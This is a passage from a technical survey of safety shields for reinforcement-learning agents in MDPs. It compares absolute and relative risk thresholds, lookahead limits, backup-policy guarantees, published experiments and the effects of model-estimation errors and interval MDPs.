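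Among the other rules, a safety ratio of 0.99 stops the drone after one cell, because the permitted increase in risk shrinks as V grows. A risk ratio with δ = 0.5 doesn't let the drone leave the pad, but if the wind blows it into cell 1, the shield lets it fly on to cell 100. The two-part rule of Brorholt and colleagues, with θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, stops the drone in cell 5. If a gust then pushes it into cell 6, no action meets the cap any more, so the shield switches to the additive margin and the drone can fly on until a crash is certain.

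### What a short lookahead leaves out

The derivation assumes an unlimited lookahead. If the shield looks only h steps ahead, a new source of risk appears. After the agent acts, h − 1 of the steps that the shield examined remain, and the margin limits the expected risk over those steps. For the next choice, however, the shield looks h steps ahead again, so one more step comes into view. Writing Vₕ for the minimum risk over h steps, the danger in this new step is Vₕ(s′) − Vₕ₋₁(s′) for the state s′ that the agent has reached. The bound for an additive margin becomes:

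Vₕ(s0) + T · ε + the expected sum of Vₕ(s′) − Vₕ₋₁(s′) over the states reached

T now has to include every step, because an action that is safest over h steps may not be safest in the long run. The margin does not affect the last term, so even with ε = 0, a shield with a lookahead of 10 steps lets the agent enter the 20-step corridor described earlier.

The three-state example shows the effect with h = 2 and ε = 0.1. Over two steps, the minimum risk in s0 is 0, so the original formula gives a bound of 0 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.2. But the shield allows the direct action both times, and the actual risk is 0.271. The formula leaves out the danger in s2, which comes within the two-step horizon only when the agent reaches s1. Reaching s1 has probability 0.9 and raises V by 0.1, so the corrected bound is 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.29.

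Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that with a finite lookahead, their risk values carry guarantees only for the next few steps. They accept this partly because their model is an approximation whose errors accumulate over longer periods.

Brorholt and colleagues measured the effect by varying the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps. Their shield uses the two-part rule with θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, and it learns the transition probabilities during training. They trained 100 agents for each setting and used the model checker PRISM to compute how likely each final policy was to produce an unsafe episode. The lookahead had a large effect in two of the five environments:

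| Lookahead h | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Brorholt and colleagues designed "crossroads" to illustrate what they call deferred risk. The agent chooses between two roads at the start and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe. On the other, the agent earns more reward but may slip into an unsafe state. They explain that with a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the agent prefers the more rewarding road and gets the same results as an agent without a shield. A lookahead of 100 steps or more covers the whole road, and the agent takes the safe road.

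The sudden change between 75 and 100 steps suggests that most of the danger lies near the end of the road. If the agent were equally likely to slip at every step, a total risk of 40.1% would mean about 0.5% per step, and a lookahead of only 12 steps would give a computed risk above 0.05. The margin κ does not affect this choice, because the safe road always meets the cap. The experiment therefore shows a general weakness of thresholds on single decisions, including relative ones.

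In "gravity", the agent collects rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, which may drag it in. The pull becomes more likely as the agent gets closer, and the later checkpoints are riskier to visit. Brorholt and colleagues note that the agent is less safe with a shorter lookahead. Staying safe greatly reduces the reward here, but the lookahead causes only part of the loss. With a lookahead of 100 steps and the true transition probabilities, the agent earned 19.86, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With learned probabilities and a cautious estimate of risk, it earned only 8.27, and 4.0% of episodes were unsafe.

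The remaining environments show little effect. In one, an aircraft has to avoid another plane, and every episode ends after 20 steps. A lookahead of 25 steps or more therefore covers the whole episode, yet 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, which is more than θ. So a threshold on single choices does not limit the risk over a whole run, even when the shield looks ahead to the end. The shield also relied mostly on its fallback in this environment.

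For tasks with a fixed length, a designer can remove the extra risk by setting the lookahead to the number of remaining steps. In a task of 50 steps, the shield would look 50 steps ahead at the first choice, 49 at the second, and so on. Every lookahead then ends at the task's last step, so the original bounds hold for the whole task. Value iteration already computes the values for all the shorter lookaheads, but the shield has to store them.

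### Checking the worst run the shield allows

The general bounds use only the margin, V(s0) and the number of choices, but a designer who has the full model can compute the worst case exactly. If the shield applies its threshold to single actions and ignores the history, the designer can delete all blocked actions from the MDP and use a model checker to compute the maximum probability of reaching a bad state. This is the highest risk over a whole run of any policy that the shield allows. Heck and colleagues use the same test when they extend their shields with memory.

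Their experiments show why the test is worthwhile. Both models used a run limit of 0.01. In the battery model, an agent that ignores safety had a whole-run risk of 0.479 with the additive shield, the same as without a shield. In the smaller drone model, the additive shield reduced the risk of an agent that acts at random from 0.962 to 0.052, which is still about five times the limit.

The test can also catch dangers beyond the shield's lookahead. A designer might compute the shield with a lookahead of 10 steps and then test the shielded MDP over the full mission. If the shield lets the agent enter a corridor that always ends in a violation, the test returns a risk of 1.

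The designer can find the largest margin that meets a run limit by repeating the check with different margins. Increasing the margin ε can only add actions, so it never lowers the worst-case risk. The set of allowed actions changes only when ε passes one of the values Q(s,a) − V(s). A model with 1,000 states and four actions per state has at most 3,000 such values above 0, so a binary search over them needs about 12 checks.

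This search takes little computation, but it may find only a very strict margin. In the three-state example with ν = 0.2, ε has to stay below 0.09. This blocks the direct action in both states, because a single margin can't allow it in only one of them.

A permissive controller gives each state its own set of allowed actions, such that the system meets its specification whichever of them the agent picks. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) covers such controllers, and *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to learning agents. Heck and colleagues point out that for agents that do not choose at random, a permissive controller is essentially the same as a memoryless shield that lists allowed actions.

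Researchers studying permissive controllers usually look for the one with the best overall permissiveness score. Heck and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. It is hard because allowing a risky action in one state leaves less of the allowed risk for other states. With 20 states that each have one optional action, there are already about a million combinations. A single margin avoids this problem because it puts all the actions in one fixed order.

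Checking the shielded MDP is also infeasible for a model as large as that of the classic PAC-MAN maze, because the check has to consider all reachable states together.

The designer must also check the shield that the agent will use. If the shield is weakened iteratively, this means checking it at the lowest δ it may reach during a run. If the shield applies its threshold to random choices, deleting the blocked actions isn't enough for this check, because the agent may still take them with some probability. In the three-state example with δ = 0.75, the agent may take the direct action with a probability of up to about 37% in each state, which raises the worst-case risk from 0.1 to about 0.165.

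### Measuring risk against a backup policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) obtains a guarantee in another way, by comparing each action with a backup policy μ instead of the safest policy. For a robot, μ might be to brake until it stops. The backup policy has to be safe enough from the initial state, but it need not be safe everywhere or earn much reward.

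Let Qμ(s,a) be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a and the backup policy makes every later choice, and let Vμ(s) be the probability if the backup policy also makes the current choice. The shield allows an action if

Qμ(s,a) ≤ Vμ(s) + η

and otherwise hands control to the backup policy for that step. The difference Qμ(s,a) − Vμ(s) is called the advantage of the action, although here a positive value means extra risk. If μ is the safest policy, the rule is the same as the additive margin.

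Wagener and colleagues prove their bound for discounted risk, which gives less weight to later violations. It equals the probability of a violation in a run that continues after each step with probability γ, and so lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Their theorem states that, whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent has a discounted risk of at most

Vμ(s0) + min(σ + η, 2γ) / (1 − γ)

where the shield's own estimate takes the place of the true Vμ(s0) if the designer doesn't know the exact value. The number σ allows for errors in the estimates. For any action, the estimated risk may fall short of the discounted average estimate for the next state by at most σ. If the estimates are exact, σ is 0.

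The proof sums the differences between the agent and the backup policy over the run, much like the derivation for the additive margin. The average length 1/(1 − γ) replaces T, so the bound grows in the same way. With γ = 0.99 and exact estimates, a margin of η = 0.001 can make the agent's risk up to 0.1 higher than the backup policy's.

Wagener and colleagues also derive a tighter bound in their proof. Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a risk-free action and one with a 0.01 chance of an immediate violation, and the backup policy always takes the risk-free one. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the theorem's bound on the risk is 1, and the tighter bound is 0.5. An agent that always takes the risky action has a discounted risk of about 0.497.

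The most useful case is η = 0, where the bound no longer grows. If the estimates are exact, the shielded agent is then at least as safe as the backup policy, however long the run. An additive margin of 0 gives a similar guarantee, but it only lets the agent take the safest actions. If the backup policy is not the safest one, η = 0 allows more actions, because the agent may take any action that is no riskier than the backup.

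In the three-state example with a run limit of 0.2, the designer could choose a backup policy that goes direct in s0 and is careful in s1, which has a whole-run risk of 0.19. With η = 0, the agent may take either action in s0 but has to be careful in s1, so its risk never exceeds 0.19. The shield guarantees this without memory, but the designer has to decide in advance where the agent may take its one risk.

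Wagener and colleagues argue that their rule has an advantage over a fixed cap in states where the backup policy can't prevent a violation. The fixed cap may block every action there, whereas their rule stops intervening and lets the agent explore. But such a state may still have a safe way out that the backup policy doesn't use. If the backup policy brakes on a railway crossing and a collision is then certain, the rule allows every other action, including both driving off the crossing and actions just as dangerous as braking. The bound remains valid because Vμ(s0) includes the chance of reaching such states, but the agent has no protection in them. The designer can reduce this problem by combining several backup policies and taking the lowest estimated risk for each action.

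Small errors in the estimates can weaken the guarantee considerably. Wagener and colleagues show that an error of up to e in each estimate adds (1 + γ) · e to σ. The bound divides σ by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 adds almost 0.2 to the bound.

SAILR also aims to make the agent safe without the shield after training. Whenever the shield intervenes, the learning algorithm treats the episode as over and records a reward of −1, so the agent learns to avoid actions that trigger the shield. If the agent's expected return in this modified task is within x of the best possible, its risk without the shield is at most the bound above plus x.

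This second guarantee depends on a relative threshold always leaving at least one action available. The agent can therefore always avoid an intervention, so a policy that is optimal in the modified task never causes one. If the shield could block every action in some state, an optimal policy might still lead there, because the rewards collected on the way could outweigh the penalty.

An experiment with the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, supports this explanation. One part of the robot's body had to stay within a certain height range. A simple shield based on the predicted height after the next step prevented all violations during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think this shield probably left some states with no allowed action. Agents trained with shields that planned several steps ahead remained safe after training.

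In the same task, SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than three algorithms for learning under safety constraints. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the relative threshold itself, because the other algorithms had no backup policy to take over, and SAILR's shields used a stricter measure of danger than the probability of a violation, based on the distance to the unsafe states.

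## When a relative threshold permits more exploration

Designers often choose a relative threshold to give the agent more room to explore. Whether it does depends on the minimum risk V in the states the agent visits. A relative threshold permits more actions than an absolute one where V is high and usually fewer where V is low.

### The condition in a single state

If one rule has a higher effective cap than another in a state, it allows every action the other allows there, plus any action whose risk lies between the two caps. The table shows when each relative rule has a higher cap than an absolute threshold λ, and where this happens for λ = 0.1.

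| Relative rule | Higher cap than λ when | Example with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive margin | V > λ − ε | ε = 0.05: V above 0.05 |
| Risk ratio | V > δλ | δ = 0.5: V above 0.05 |
| Safety ratio | V > 1 − (1 − λ)/ρ | ρ = 0.95: V above about 0.053 |

With these settings, all three rules begin to permit more exploration than the absolute threshold at almost the same minimum risk, but they differ from one another below and above that risk.

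Where the agent can be perfectly safe, V is 0 and the risk-ratio rule allows only riskless actions, unless δ = 0, which turns the shield off. With δ > 0, the rule therefore never allows more in such a state than an absolute threshold does. An additive margin allows more than the absolute threshold only if ε > λ, and the two rules are identical there if ε = λ. Jansen and colleagues argue that accepting small short-term risks may make exploration more efficient and limit long-term risk, but the risk-ratio rule they define in the same paper forbids any such risk where V = 0 and δ > 0.

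When the minimum risk V is between 0 and λ, either an absolute or a relative threshold can permit more exploration. With V = 0.02, the additive margin caps risk at 0.07 and the risk ratio caps it at 0.04, so both are stricter than the absolute threshold λ = 0.1. With V = 0.08, their caps are 0.13 and 0.16, so both are looser than λ.

Once V exceeds λ, no action meets the absolute threshold, so the comparison depends on the absolute rule's fallback. If the fallback permits only the safest action, a relative rule permits more actions only when another action falls within its margin. If the fallback is an additive margin of the same size, as in the two-part rule, the relative rule permits no extra actions.

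A longer lookahead can raise V, so a relative threshold can permit more exploration than the absolute threshold in a state where it previously permitted less.

### A corridor and a ledge

Suppose an agent has two actions in a corridor, with risks of 0 and 0.03, and three on a ledge, with risks of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.60. The rules allow the following actions:

| Rule | Allowed in the corridor | Allowed on the ledge |
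|---|---|---|
| Absolute, λ = 0.1 | 0 and 0.03 | none |
| Additive margin, ε = 0.05 | 0 and 0.03 | 0.30 and 0.34 |
| Risk ratio, δ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.30, 0.34 and 0.60 |
| Safety ratio, ρ = 0.95 | 0 and 0.03 | 0.30 |

The additive margin matches the absolute threshold in the corridor and gives the agent a choice of actions on the ledge. The risk ratio is the most permissive on the ledge, where it allows an action twice as dangerous as the safest, but it leaves the agent no choice in the corridor. The safety ratio's cap on the ledge is 0.335, far above λ, but it still allows only the safest action there, as would an absolute threshold that falls back to the safest action.

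How much the agent can explore also depends on which states it can reach. Suppose that the risk of 0.03 in the corridor comes from a one-in-ten chance of ending up on the ledge, and that the agent is otherwise safe. If the agent starts in the corridor, it can never take the action that leads to the ledge under the risk ratio, so it never gets to use the three actions allowed there, and its whole-run risk is 0. Under the additive margin, the agent can reach the ledge and take the action with a risk of 0.34, for a whole-run risk of at most 0.1 · 0.34 = 0.034. With the absolute threshold and a fallback to the safest action, the maximum is 0.03. The extra choice on the ledge adds 0.004 to the maximum whole-run risk.

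If the agent starts on the ledge, the order changes, and the risk ratio permits a whole-run risk of 0.60, compared with 0.34 for the additive margin and 0.30 for the absolute threshold with its fallback. The risk ratio therefore gives the agent more freedom mainly in models where danger is unavoidable from the start, and it does so by permitting much more risk.

### Allowed choices at three run limits

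Heck and colleagues measured how much several shields allow in their four models. The pit model is a slippery corridor on a 5 × 3 grid. The two drone delivery models use 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 grids, with fixed obstacles and a zone where the drone may hit other drones. The battery model has 797 states.

Each model has three agents. A greedy agent pursues the reward and ignores safety, a timid agent learned from rewards modified to favour safe choices, and a random agent picks each available action with equal probability. The run limits are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in the pit model and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 in the others. This makes 36 combinations of model, agent and limit.

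For each combination, Heck and colleagues report the agent's risk over the whole run and the "ratio of allowed actions", which is the expected share of the agent's choices that the shield leaves unchanged in the first 50 steps. The shields apply the threshold to the average risk of a random mixture of actions, which is about 0.41 for a random agent on the ledge. With an additive margin of 0.05, the shield therefore blocks the whole mixture, although it would allow two of the three actions individually.

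The risk-ratio shield matched the classical one in all 36 combinations because the initial minimum risk is always 0. The additive shield matched the classical shield in 10 combinations and allowed almost every choice in 12 others. It exceeded the run limit in 12 combinations, seven of them in the battery model.

These violations reflect the chosen margins more than a problem with additive margins in general. With ε = 0, the additive shield is the classical shield, which had a risk of 0 in every model. Some margin would therefore have met every limit, though perhaps without allowing anything beyond what the classical shield allows. The paper, including its appendix on the evaluation, gives neither the margins nor the method for choosing them. The margins evidently depended on the run limit, since the results for the same model and agent change with it. The *Artifact supplement for "Shields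 to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs"* (2026) contains the source code and original logs, from which it should be possible to recover the margins.

The comparison is with the online shield, which adds permitted choices between runs and guarantees the run limit. The table shows selected results, with the share of allowed choices first and the whole-run risk in brackets.

| Model and agent | Risk without shield | ν | Classical | Additive | Online |
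|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, greedy | 0.479 | 0.01 | 77.1% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 79.0% (0.010) |
| Battery, greedy | 0.479 | 0.2 | 77.1% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 87.0% (0.062) |
| Pit, greedy | 0.125 | 0.1 | 2.0% (0) | 2.0% (0) | 20.4% (0.100) |
| Pit, random | 0.733 | 0.2 | 11.6% (0) | 11.6% (0) | 19.0% (0.199) |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.240 | 0.05 | 20.7% (0) | 21.1% (0.001) | 25.4% (0.049) |
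| Small drone, timid | 0.014 | 0.05 | 55.4% (0) | 72.8% (0.002) | 81.1% (0.008) |
| Small drone, timid | 0.014 | 0.2 | 55.4% (0) | 100% (0.014) | 81.0% (0.009) |
| Small drone, random | 0.962 | 0.2 | 72.2% (0) | 83.9% (0.052) | 72.2% (0.000) |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.912 | 0.2 | 16.0% (0) | 91.5% (0.139) | 73.3% (0.197) |

In the battery model, the additive shield did not change the greedy agent's risk. The online shield brought that risk within each limit and was still more permissive than the classical shield. At stricter limits, the additive shield often left permitted risk unused, as it did with the greedy agent in the pit model.

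The additive shield met the run limit in 24 combinations. The online shield allowed more choices in 12 of these, the additive shield allowed more in nine, and the two tied in three. Eight of the nine combinations where the additive shield allowed more choices were at the loosest limit, 0.2.

In six of the nine cases, the agent was already within the limit without a shield, so the best a shield could do was block nothing. An additive shield with a wide margin does this easily. The online shield can't, because it has to guard against every policy the agent might follow, and it blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it.

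The other three successes are better evidence for an additive margin, because the shield had to make a dangerous agent comply. The difference was only 0.1 percentage points for the random agent in the large drone model, but 12 and 18 points in the other two cases (the last two rows of the table). Heck and colleagues acknowledge these two, along with the timid agent in the small drone model, as exceptions to their finding that, among shields that meet the limit, their own allow the most.

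The greedy agent in the large drone model is the most striking case, because the additive shield allowed more choices at a lower risk. This is probably because the online shield accepts proposals in the order they arrive, as long as the worst case stays within the limit. A few choices that add a lot of risk can use up the limit and keep out many that add little, whereas an additive margin rejects the high-risk choices from the start. The offline version, built from a log of a million steps, fits this explanation. It allowed 74.3% of choices and had a risk of 0.200, exactly the limit. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering early proposals through another shield to avoid the problem, and an additive margin could serve as that filter.

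Heck and colleagues calculated the additive shield's risk with a model checker, but estimated the online shield's risk from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which seem to miss later violations. In the battery model, the optimistic shield allowed practically all the greedy agent's choices, yet its simulated risk was about 0.165, while the model checker gave 0.479 for the unshielded agent. The online shield's true risk may therefore be higher than the table shows, but the proof still guarantees that it stays within the limit.

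### Allowed choices and exploration

The share of allowed choices is a poor measure of exploration, as several of the results illustrate.

In the pit model, the classical shield allowed 2% of the greedy agent's choices. The agent may have proposed the same blocked action repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many different actions the shield ruled out. It also doesn't show what the agent did instead. When Heck and colleagues' shields block a single risky action, they replace it with a random choice among the safest ones. A greedy agent could therefore visit more states when the shield blocks it than when it follows its usual route.

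Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield may instead slow exploration by overwriting the agent's actions. They suggest replacing a blocked action with a similar one or with the agent's second choice. Two shields that allow the same share of choices can therefore lead to different amounts of exploration because they replace blocked choices differently.

The measure also depends heavily on the agent. In the large drone model, the classical shield allowed 98.7% of the timid agent's choices and 16% of the greedy agent's, because the timid agent rarely proposes anything risky. Such an agent may learn little about the model however permissive the shield is.

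For the random agent in the same model, the classical, additive, online and offline shields allowed between 76.2% and 76.6% of choices, while the agent's whole-run risk ranged from 0 to 0.101. The random agent proposes the same mixture every time it returns to a state, so these figures don't show whether a shield would let it try the actions in that mixture one by one.

Blocking even a small share of choices can also greatly limit exploration. Suppose an agent makes 99 harmless moves in a room for every attempt to leave through a door, and leaving carries a risk of 0.06. An additive margin of 0.05 blocks the door, while an absolute threshold of 0.1 allows it. The margin allows 99% of the agent's choices and the threshold allows 100%, but under the margin the agent never sees the rest of the building. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that converge without a shield also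 converge with one, provided that the shield doesn't change over time. But the agent can converge only to a policy that the shield allows, so more training doesn't help.

The agents' policies were fixed, so the experiments measure only how often a shield interferes with a given behaviour. Measuring exploration would require training agents under each shield and recording how many different states and actions they try, how quickly they improve and how much reward they earn in the end.

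### Comparing rules at the same whole-run risk

Loosening any threshold permits more exploration. To compare two threshold rules fairly, the designer should first set a limit on the risk over a whole run, then loosen each rule as far as that limit permits. The limit should apply to the riskiest policy that each shield allows, because a learning agent's risk changes during training.

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor with probability 0.9 and on the ledge with probability 0.1, then makes the only choice of the run. This corridor has actions with risks of 0.01 and 0.06, so no behaviour is free of risk. The ledge has the same three actions as before. An agent that always takes the safest action has a whole-run risk of 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.30 = 0.039.

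Allowing the riskier action in the corridor adds 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045 to the worst-case risk, while allowing the second action on the ledge adds 0.1 · 0.04 = 0.004. The table shows what each rule allows at the loosest setting that stays within the limit. The absolute threshold includes a fallback to the safest action.

| Run limit ν | Absolute with fallback | Additive margin | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
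| 0.05 | corridor: 0.01; ledge: 0.30 | corridor: 0.01; ledge: 0.30, 0.34 | corridor: 0.01; ledge: 0.30, 0.34 |
| 0.085 | corridor: 0.01, 0.06; ledge: 0.30 | corridor: 0.01; ledge: 0.30, 0.34 | corridor: 0.01; ledge: 0.30, 0.34, 0.60 |
| 0.09 | corridor: 0.01, 0.06; ledge: 0.30, 0.34 | corridor: 0.01, 0.06; ledge: 0.30, 0.34 | corridor: 0.01; ledge: 0.30, 0.34, 0.60 |

With ν = 0.05, only the relative rules leave the agent any choice. To allow the action with a risk of 0.34 on the ledge, the absolute threshold would have to be at least 0.34. It would then also allow the riskier action in the corridor, and the worst-case risk would rise to 0.088.

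With ν = 0.085, the absolute threshold gives the agent a choice in nine runs out of ten, while the relative rules do so in only one. The risk ratio allows the most actions on the ledge, but the agent is rarely there. With ν = 0.09, the absolute threshold and the additive margin allow the same actions.

A relative threshold tends to concentrate the permitted risk in dangerous states, while an absolute one tends to concentrate it in safer states. Which rule leads to more exploration depends on how often the agent is in each kind of state and what it could learn there. An agent that needs to practise recovering from bad situations may benefit from a relative rule, while an agent that has to search a large, fairly safe area may do better with an absolute one.

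A model in which perfect safety is always attainable can't show whether a relative threshold permits more exploration than an absolute one. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that has to choose four times between a riskless action and one with a 0.1 chance of a violation. Because the riskless action is always available, V is 0 before every choice, and an additive margin of ε is identical to an absolute threshold of λ = ε.

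In the models of Heck and colleagues, too, the agent can avoid all risk from the start, so an additive margin can differ from an absolute threshold of the same size only after the agent has taken a risk or the shield has let it take one. They did not test an absolute threshold. In PAC-MAN and the warehouse, Jansen and colleagues compared their relative shield only with using no shield, and Könighofer and colleagues varied only an absolute threshold in their drone experiment.

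The missing experiment would compare relative and absolute thresholds at the same risk over a whole run, in models where no behaviour is perfectly safe. Some of these models should have a similar minimum risk in every state, and others should mix fairly safe states with very dangerous ones. The absolute threshold should have a fallback for states where it blocks every action, since otherwise the relative threshold would do better simply because it always leaves the agent an action. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could serve as a benchmark, because it preserves the highest reward attainable within the limit on whole-run risk when the minimum-risk values are exact.

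The experiment should also count all violations during training and continue until the agent has learned its task. If Jansen and colleagues are right that small early risks can reduce long-term risk, a more permissive shield might cause more violations in the first few hundred runs but fewer by the time the agent has learned its task.

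## What happens when the model is wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that the model's transition probabilities are correct. Designers usually estimate these probabilities from data, so the computed risks contain errors. A relative threshold is less sensitive than a fixed cap to some of these errors and more sensitive to others. It can also restrict an agent to a dangerous route only because the agent has more data about that route than about a safer one.

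### How errors reach each test

Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within d of the true one in total variation, so the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most d. For an action with two outcomes, d is the maximum error in the probability of either one.

A bound on the error in the h-step risk follows by induction. The wrong distribution at the first step changes Q(s,a) by at most d, because the minimum risks in the average all lie between 0 and 1. The rest of the error comes from the remaining h − 1 steps, each of which also adds at most d. The computed risk is therefore off by at most

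η = h · d

where η is an error and has nothing to do with the margin of Wagener and colleagues. With d = 0.01 and a lookahead of 10, η is 0.1. The actual error can come close to this. If the model gives an action no risk and it really has a 0.01 chance of a violation at every step, the risk over ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.096. With a lookahead of 100, the bound is 1 and therefore uninformative.

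An absolute threshold λ can thus allow an action whose true risk is as high as λ + η. An additive margin can allow an action whose risk exceeds the true minimum by as much as ε + 2η, since the shield may underestimate Q(s,a) and overestimate V(s) by up to η each. Under the safety-ratio rule, the chance of staying safe can fall short of the required level by up to (1 + ρ) · η, which is just under 2η when ρ is close to 1.

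Errors also weaken the result that a relative threshold never removes a safest action. The shield keeps the action that is safest in the model, which may not be the safest in reality. The truly safest action has a computed risk of at most V + η, and the computed minimum is at least V − η, so an additive margin is certain to keep this action only if ε is at least 2η. In the example with η = 0.1, ε must be at least 0.2, which is too loose for most purposes.

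The 2η figure assumes that the two errors have opposite signs. An error that raises or lowers the risk of every action equally cancels in the additive test, while a fixed cap is off by the full amount. Suppose that in the three-state example, the last step in s2 has a 0.2 chance of a violation instead of the model's 0.1. Every run that reaches s2 has to take this step, so both actions in s0 are riskier than they are in the model.

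| Quantity in s0 | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the careful action (V) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Risk of the direct action | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Ratio of risks, careful to direct | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Ratio of chances of staying safe, direct to careful | 0.9 | 0.9 |

An absolute threshold of 0.2 allows the direct action, although its true risk is 0.28. An additive margin of 0.09 also allows it, correctly, because the true difference is 0.08. The safety ratio doesn't change. The risk ratio changes considerably, and with δ = 0.6 the shield blocks an action that it would allow given the true risks.

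Errors of this kind are plausible, since a wind forecast that is too low affects every direction a drone might fly. But an error in only one action's outcome doesn't cancel. If the direct action has a 0.15 chance of an immediate violation instead of 0.1, only its own risk changes, and every rule uses the wrong figure. The cancellation also doesn't reduce the whole-run risk, which is 0.2 instead of 0.1 even for an agent that is always careful.

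### Ratios of small risks

The risk-ratio rule is unstable when the minimum risk is close to zero. Suppose two actions have true risks of 0.002 and 0.005. With δ = 0.5, the shield should block the second, because it is 2.5 times as risky as the first. If both estimates are off by 0.001, the computed risks may be 0.003 and 0.004, and the second action passes. The same errors would hardly matter with a fixed cap of 0.01 or an additive margin of 0.01.

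Overestimating risk can also loosen the risk-ratio rule. An engineer who is unsure about a model might add 0.05 to every risk as a precaution. This makes a shield with a fixed cap stricter and has no effect on one with an additive margin. But suppose the true risks of two actions are 0 and 0.05. The risk-ratio rule with δ = 0.5 correctly blocks the second action, but allows it when the risks are padded to 0.05 and 0.10.

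The rule is more stable if the designer knows each transition probability to within a factor of 1 ± e. The probability of a path of h steps is a product of h transition probabilities, so it is correct to within a factor between (1 − e)ʰ and (1 + e)ʰ. The same holds for a sum over paths, and therefore for Q(s,a) and V(s). Their ratio is then distorted by a factor of at most

((1 + e) / (1 − e))ʰ

For e = 0.02 and h = 10, the factor is about 1.49. A shield with δ = 0.5, which should allow at most twice the minimum risk, may then allow almost three times the minimum. To be sure of staying within twice the minimum, the designer has to raise δ to about 0.75. With a lookahead of 100, the factor could reach 55.

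The rarer an event is, the more data it takes to estimate its probability to a given relative accuracy. Estimating a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of 2% of its value takes about 22,500 observations, while a probability of 0.001 takes about 2.5 million. Most violations that a shield has to prevent are rare, so designers will seldom have enough data for a reliable ratio.

### Intervals from counts

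Instead of a single estimate, the designer can give each transition probability an interval. The result is an interval MDP, which stands for every MDP whose probabilities lie within the intervals. Galesloot and colleagues build one from a dataset by counting how often each action led to each next state. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the half-width of the interval:

√( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

N is the number of times the action appears in that state in the dataset, and δ_T is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value (unrelated to the δ of the risk-ratio rule). Jansen and colleagues use the observed frequencies directly. For a PAC-MAN ghost that went north in 70 out of 100 observations, the half-width for δ_T = 0.05 is 0.136, so the interval for the true probability runs from about 0.56 to 0.84.

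A shield needs all the intervals to be correct at once. Galesloot and colleagues accept a 10% chance that any of them is wrong and divide it equally among the transitions. In a model with 1,000 transitions, δ_T is then 0.0001, which gives these half-widths:

| Observations N of the action | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.704 |
| 100 | 0.223 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 |

A larger model widens the intervals only slightly. With a million transitions, the half-width for 100 observations is 0.29. Collecting 100 observations of every action in every state is the difficult part, and halving an interval's width takes four times as many.

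Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency, but Galesloot and colleagues centre theirs on an estimate that starts with all outcomes equally likely and moves towards the frequency as data come in. If an action has two possible outcomes and one of them occurred once in 100 tries, the setting they use for Frozen Lake gives that outcome an estimate of 0.046 rather than 0.01. The difference is small compared with the interval's half-width of 0.22, but a full proof would have to account for it.

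The method also makes the strong assumption that the designer knows which transitions are possible. If the graph leaves out a danger, that danger gets a probability of exactly zero, however wide the other intervals are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who use interval models for their risk budget, also consider an unknown graph, for which they require a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur. For example, if every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, a given outcome has at most a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 tries, and almost no chance of not appearing in 1,000.

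### Robust and optimistic shields

An interval MDP gives every action a range of risks. A robust shield uses the highest risk that the intervals permit, and an optimistic shield uses the lowest. A version of value iteration computes both risks. For the highest risk, each step moves as much probability as the intervals allow to the most dangerous next states, while keeping the total at 1. If an action has no data, all of its probability goes to the worst possible outcome, much as the opponent in the classical shield's game would choose. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can compute both risks.

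Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ_I, a robust shield with a fixed cap θ allows only actions whose true risk is at most θ. Here δ_I is the 10% chance of a wrong interval. This holds because, if the intervals contain the true probabilities, an action's true risk cannot exceed its worst-case risk, so an action that meets the cap in the worst case also meets it in reality.

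This argument doesn't hold for a relative rule. Suppose action A has a risk between 0.05 and 0.30, and action B has a risk between 0.01 and 0.31. The lowest worst-case risk is 0.30, so an additive margin of 0.02 allows both. But the true risks may be 0.30 for A and 0.01 for B, so A's risk would exceed the minimum by 0.29.

To guarantee the margin, the shield would have to compare the worst case of each action with the best case of the safest one. In this example, the cap would be 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, and the shield would block both actions. A relative rule on an interval MDP therefore can't provide both of its main benefits, always leaving an action available and guaranteeing that the allowed actions are nearly as safe as possible.

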